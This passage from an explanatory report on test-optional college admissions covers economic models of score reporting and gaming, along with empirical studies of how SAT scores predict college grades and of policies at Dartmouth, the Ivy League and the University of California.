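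The model was calibrated with records of students who entered the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997, using later college grades as a measure of skill. Group B consists of students from the poorer half of high schools. The simulated college has 10,000 applicants and 1,000 places, and 40 percent of group B take the test.

| Other information | Who in B takes the test | Average grades, with / without test | B's share, with / without test |
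|---|---|---|---|
| High-school class rank | Chosen at random | 3.38 / 3.33 | 23.7% / 35.7% |
| High-school class rank | Those for whom it pays | 3.42 / 3.33 | 40.8% / 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | Chosen at random | 3.66 / 3.74 | 29.4% / 52.4% |
| First-year college grades | Those for whom it pays | 3.76 / 3.74 | 52.5% / 52.4% |

Dropping the test improves both outcomes only in the third row. That row relies on first-year college grades, which a college choosing among high-school students doesn't have, so it is closer to transfer admissions. The first two rows matter more for ordinary applicants, and in them the effect on B's share depends on whether able students take the test despite the barriers. Hyman found that many college-ready poor students in Michigan took no entrance exam, which suggests that many don't. The simulation can't show how many do, because almost everyone in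 the Texas data had a score and the researchers had to invent the barriers.

Whether an applicant takes the test can also depend on her chances at a second college that doesn't require it. Suppose a place at the preferred college, which requires the test, is worth 3, a place at the second is worth 2, and the test costs 0.5. An applicant with no chance at the second college takes the test if her chance at the first is above 0.5 ÷ 3, or 17 percent. One who is sure of a place at the second would gain only 1 by getting into the first, so she takes the test only if her chance there is above 50 percent. Some weaker applicants therefore take the test while slightly stronger ones skip it, and the preferred college can end up with the weaker class.

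### Less weight instead of none

In this model the test costs something to take, but nobody can pay to raise a score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the opposite case. An applicant with true score η shows the score

x = η + mβγ

where β is the weight the college puts on the score, γ is how readily she games it, and m is how strongly applicants in general respond. The college estimates η by βx plus a constant. A higher weight makes better use of the score but also encourages gaming, and because γ differs between people, the college can't simply subtract the gamed points.

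If γ is unrelated to η, the college's average squared error, as a share of the variance in true scores, is

(1 − β)² + kβ⁴

where k is the variance of the gamed points at full weight, again relative to that of true scores. Take k = 1. A college that trusts the score fully has an error of 1, no better than ignoring it. If it keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, it settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Close to 0.68, a slightly lower weight costs almost nothing in wasted information, while the reduction in gaming makes every score more informative.

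The best weight is still well above zero, and with realistic coaching it is close to 1. If half of test takers gain 30 SAT points, as in the earlier example, k is about 0.006 and the best weight is 0.99, so accuracy alone justifies a discount of about 1 percent. A college that also cared about what families spend would choose a lower weight, but Frankel and Kartik leave that cost out. They point out that a college in a competitive market puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone underuses SAT scores.

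When the test counts for less, other parts of the application count for more, and those may cost less to improve. In the earlier example with a test and an essay, A could add 25 points to the weighted sum through essay help, and B could add 10 through test preparation. If the college drops the test, A can still add 25, but B has to switch to essays and can add only 6.25. The gap between their gains widens from 15 points to 18.75.

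Some evidence supports the direction of the effect in this example. Garg and colleagues cite a study of 60,000 applications in which essays were more strongly related to household income than SAT scores were. Chatbots may since have weakened the link between essays and income. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) cites research by Chetty, Deming and Friedman which found that counsellors' recommendations also favour richer applicants at elite colleges and do not predict how well students do there.

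### What a missing score tells the college

Many colleges let applicants decide whether to send a score. In the simplest theory this makes no difference, because of a process economists call *unravelling*. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone has one. If nobody sent a score, the college would assume everyone had the average of 50, so applicants above 50 would gain by sending theirs. The rest would average 25, so those above 25 would send theirs too, and so on until only the lowest scorers withheld theirs.

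The unraveling stops early if some applicants have no score to send. Suppose a fifth couldn't take the test and the college can't tell who they are. Then everyone with a score below 31 withholds it, and the college correctly estimates that applicants who send no score average 31. Those who couldn't take the test would have averaged 50, so the college underestimates them by an average of 19 points because it can't distinguish them from low scorers who withheld their scores.

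Liu and Garg (2021), in *Test-optional Policies*, ask whether a college can keep the common promise not to penalise a missing score. They take the promise to mean that, among applicants with the same grades and other features, those with and without access to the test should have the same distribution of estimated skill. They prove that a college that uses scores can keep this promise only if it knows who had access and is willing to admit partly at random. If it doesn't know who had access, it must ignore scores altogether to keep the promise.

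The randomness is necessary because giving every applicant without access the average score can change how many of them get in. Suppose their scores would have been spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the cutoff is 60. A college that gave each of them the average, 50, would reject them all, although 40 percent would have scored at least 60. If it instead drew each applicant's score at random from 0 to 100, about 40 percent would get in. The draw is fair to them as a group, but someone who would have scored 90 has the same chance of admission as someone who would have scored 20.

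A college can also announce what score it will assign to applicants who don't submit one. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023) call this the *imputed* score in *Test-Optional Admissions*. An applicant submits her own score only if it is higher. Under a "no adverse inference" rule, the college imputes the score it would expect from her other features, ignoring the fact that she withheld her score. An applicant who scored 50 but whose grades predict 70 can then withhold her score and be treated as if she had scored 70. An applicant who scored 65 but whose grades predict 50 submits her score and ranks below the first. If good grades and activities are more common in group A, this rule protects A's weak test takers and puts B's strong ones at a disadvantage.

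Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, observed this pattern in a laboratory. Participants played 50 rounds of an admissions game in which they had a private score and a public record, each from 1 to 5, and a computer admitted the half it believed had the highest totals. When the computer treated unreported scores harshly, 22 percent of participants with the lowest score reported it, compared with 94 percent of those with the highest. Among participants with a score of 3, 90 percent of those with the weakest public record reported it, but 21 percent of those with the strongest did.

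Chen and Jin then simulated 16 versions of optional reporting. Requiring scores gave a better-prepared and more diverse class than 11 of them, and ignoring scores was worst on both counts. The other five gave a more diverse but less prepared class than requiring scores did, and only because participants misjudged how the computer treated unreported scores. The game favours testing by design, since the college values the score itself and nobody can pay to raise one. In their extensions, optional reporting had more room to raise diversity when the test was very noisy.

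Dessein and colleagues report that under broad conditions, a college that can use scores as it likes and commit to a rule never gains by making them optional, even if preparation costs differ between applicants. They attribute test-optional policies to outside pressure. Suppose a college wants to admit fencers more than the public wants it to. If it treats fencers who don't submit a score as if they had a very high one, none of them will submit. The public then sees only a group with a respectable average score, not the low scores of individual fencers, and the college can admit them all with less criticism.

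The same model implies that a college that must follow a fixed rule for treating applicants who don't submit scores does better by requiring scores if it faces little public pressure or largely agrees with the public. A ban on race-based admissions can lead a college to ignore scores instead if the applicants it favours score lower, because it can no longer take their group into account.

### How well scores predict college grades

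In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) examined 14,620 students at several of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Among students of similar background, those with an SAT score of 1600 had first-year grades about 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those with a score of 1200. A comparable difference in high-school grades, between 3.2 and 4.0, was associated with a difference of less than 0.1 points. Students who had withheld their scores did about as well as those who had reported roughly 1300.

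If coaching raised richer students' scores without improving their college work, poorer students with the same scores should have earned better college grades. In the study, they did slightly worse, with grades 0.04 lower in the lowest income group than among other students at a score of 1400. If coaching had added 30 such points to every richer student's score and none to any poorer student's, poorer students' grades should have been about 0.03 higher. With a realistic gap of 20 percentage points in the share of students who take coaching, the predicted advantage falls to 0.006, which is too small for these data to detect. Paid work or money worries in the first year could also have hidden an effect.

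Even so, the result does not support the idea, which Hu and colleagues allowed for, that poorer applicants qualify at a lower score. It covers only students who enrolled, and those admitted with low scores presumably had other strengths. Scores may also predict less well elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Chicago public-school students in which high-school grades predicted college graduation much better than the ACT did. They also cite research at the University of California, which had mixed results.

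### Scores that would have helped

When Dartmouth College made test scores optional, 46 percent of applicants withheld them. The college had scores on file for about a fifth of these applicants, but its admissions officers did not use them. Sacerdote and colleagues could therefore compare applicants who withheld their scores with applicants who submitted similar ones. They classed first-generation students and applicants from poorer neighbourhoods or very disadvantaged high schools as less advantaged.

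Dartmouth considers applicants' backgrounds when it evaluates their scores. When it still required scores, less advantaged applicants who scored from 1400 to 1440 had an 8.0 percent chance of admission, compared with 3.8 percent for others in that range. Yet once scores were optional, about half of the applicants in that range submitted them, whatever their background. They could look up the median score of enrolled students, 1520, but not how much lower a score could be and still help an applicant from a struggling school.

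Less advantaged applicants who scored at least 1420 had a 10.2 percent chance of admission if they reported the score and 2.9 percent if they withheld it. Reporting mattered much less for more advantaged applicants, probably because the college already knew their schools. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reporting, since applicants who sent scores could have had stronger applications in other ways. It also assumes that the withheld scores on file are typical of all withheld scores from similar applicants.

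The harm comes from applicants not knowing the rule, so a college could reduce it by publishing the scores that help applicants from each kind of school. This wouldn't help people who never took the test. Because places are limited, some of the high scorers who gained admission would also displace other applicants. Sacerdote and colleagues think withholding scores mainly benefited less advantaged applicants with low scores.

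### Applications and enrolment

Optional testing brought Dartmouth many more applications but did not make the pool more disadvantaged. Sacerdote and colleagues compared two admissions cycles from before the pandemic with two from after it. Applications rose from 42,000 to 57,000, while the less advantaged share fell from about 25 to 20 percent. The number of less advantaged applicants still rose by roughly 900.

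National data show a similar pattern in applications but a clearer change in who enrolled. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) uses records from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021. Underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates once scores were optional. But elite colleges enrolled more students with low scores and high grades, especially first-generation and lower-income students. More high scorers went to less selective colleges.

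So optional testing did help some of the applicants whom test costs burden, although the pandemic's wider disruption makes the policy's effect hard to isolate. Whether it helped qualified applicants, in the sense used in the running example, depends on how those students did at college. According to a review cited by Dessein and colleagues, studies from before the pandemic mostly found little effect on diversity, though colleges' reported average scores rose because low scorers withheld theirs.

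### Testing policy in late 2026

The most selective colleges have largely gone back to requiring scores. In June 2026, Columbia became the last of the eight Ivy League universities to announce that it would restore a requirement, starting with the 2027–28 admissions cycle (Leton, 2026, *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*). Yale had announced its decision in May. Columbia cited a faculty review that found scores useful for predicting student success, and Princeton, Cornell and Yale had reached similar conclusions. In September, Notre Dame announced that it would require scores again in the same cycle, along with broader measures on access and affordability (Notre Dame News, *Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants*).

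MIT restored its test requirement in 2022, arguing that scores help it find disadvantaged students who are ready for its courses but whose schools offer little advanced work. Garg and colleagues' model includes this benefit, the information a test gives about applicants.

The vast majority of American colleges were still test-optional in April 2025, according to Chen and Jin. The University of California goes further and ignores scores even if applicants send them. In May 2026, more than 3,000 of its science, technology, engineering and mathematics faculty signed a letter asking it to reconsider, citing students' weak preparation in mathematics, writing and verbal reasoning, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC’s consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026). In June, the university's admissions board said it would consider bringing back the test requirement.
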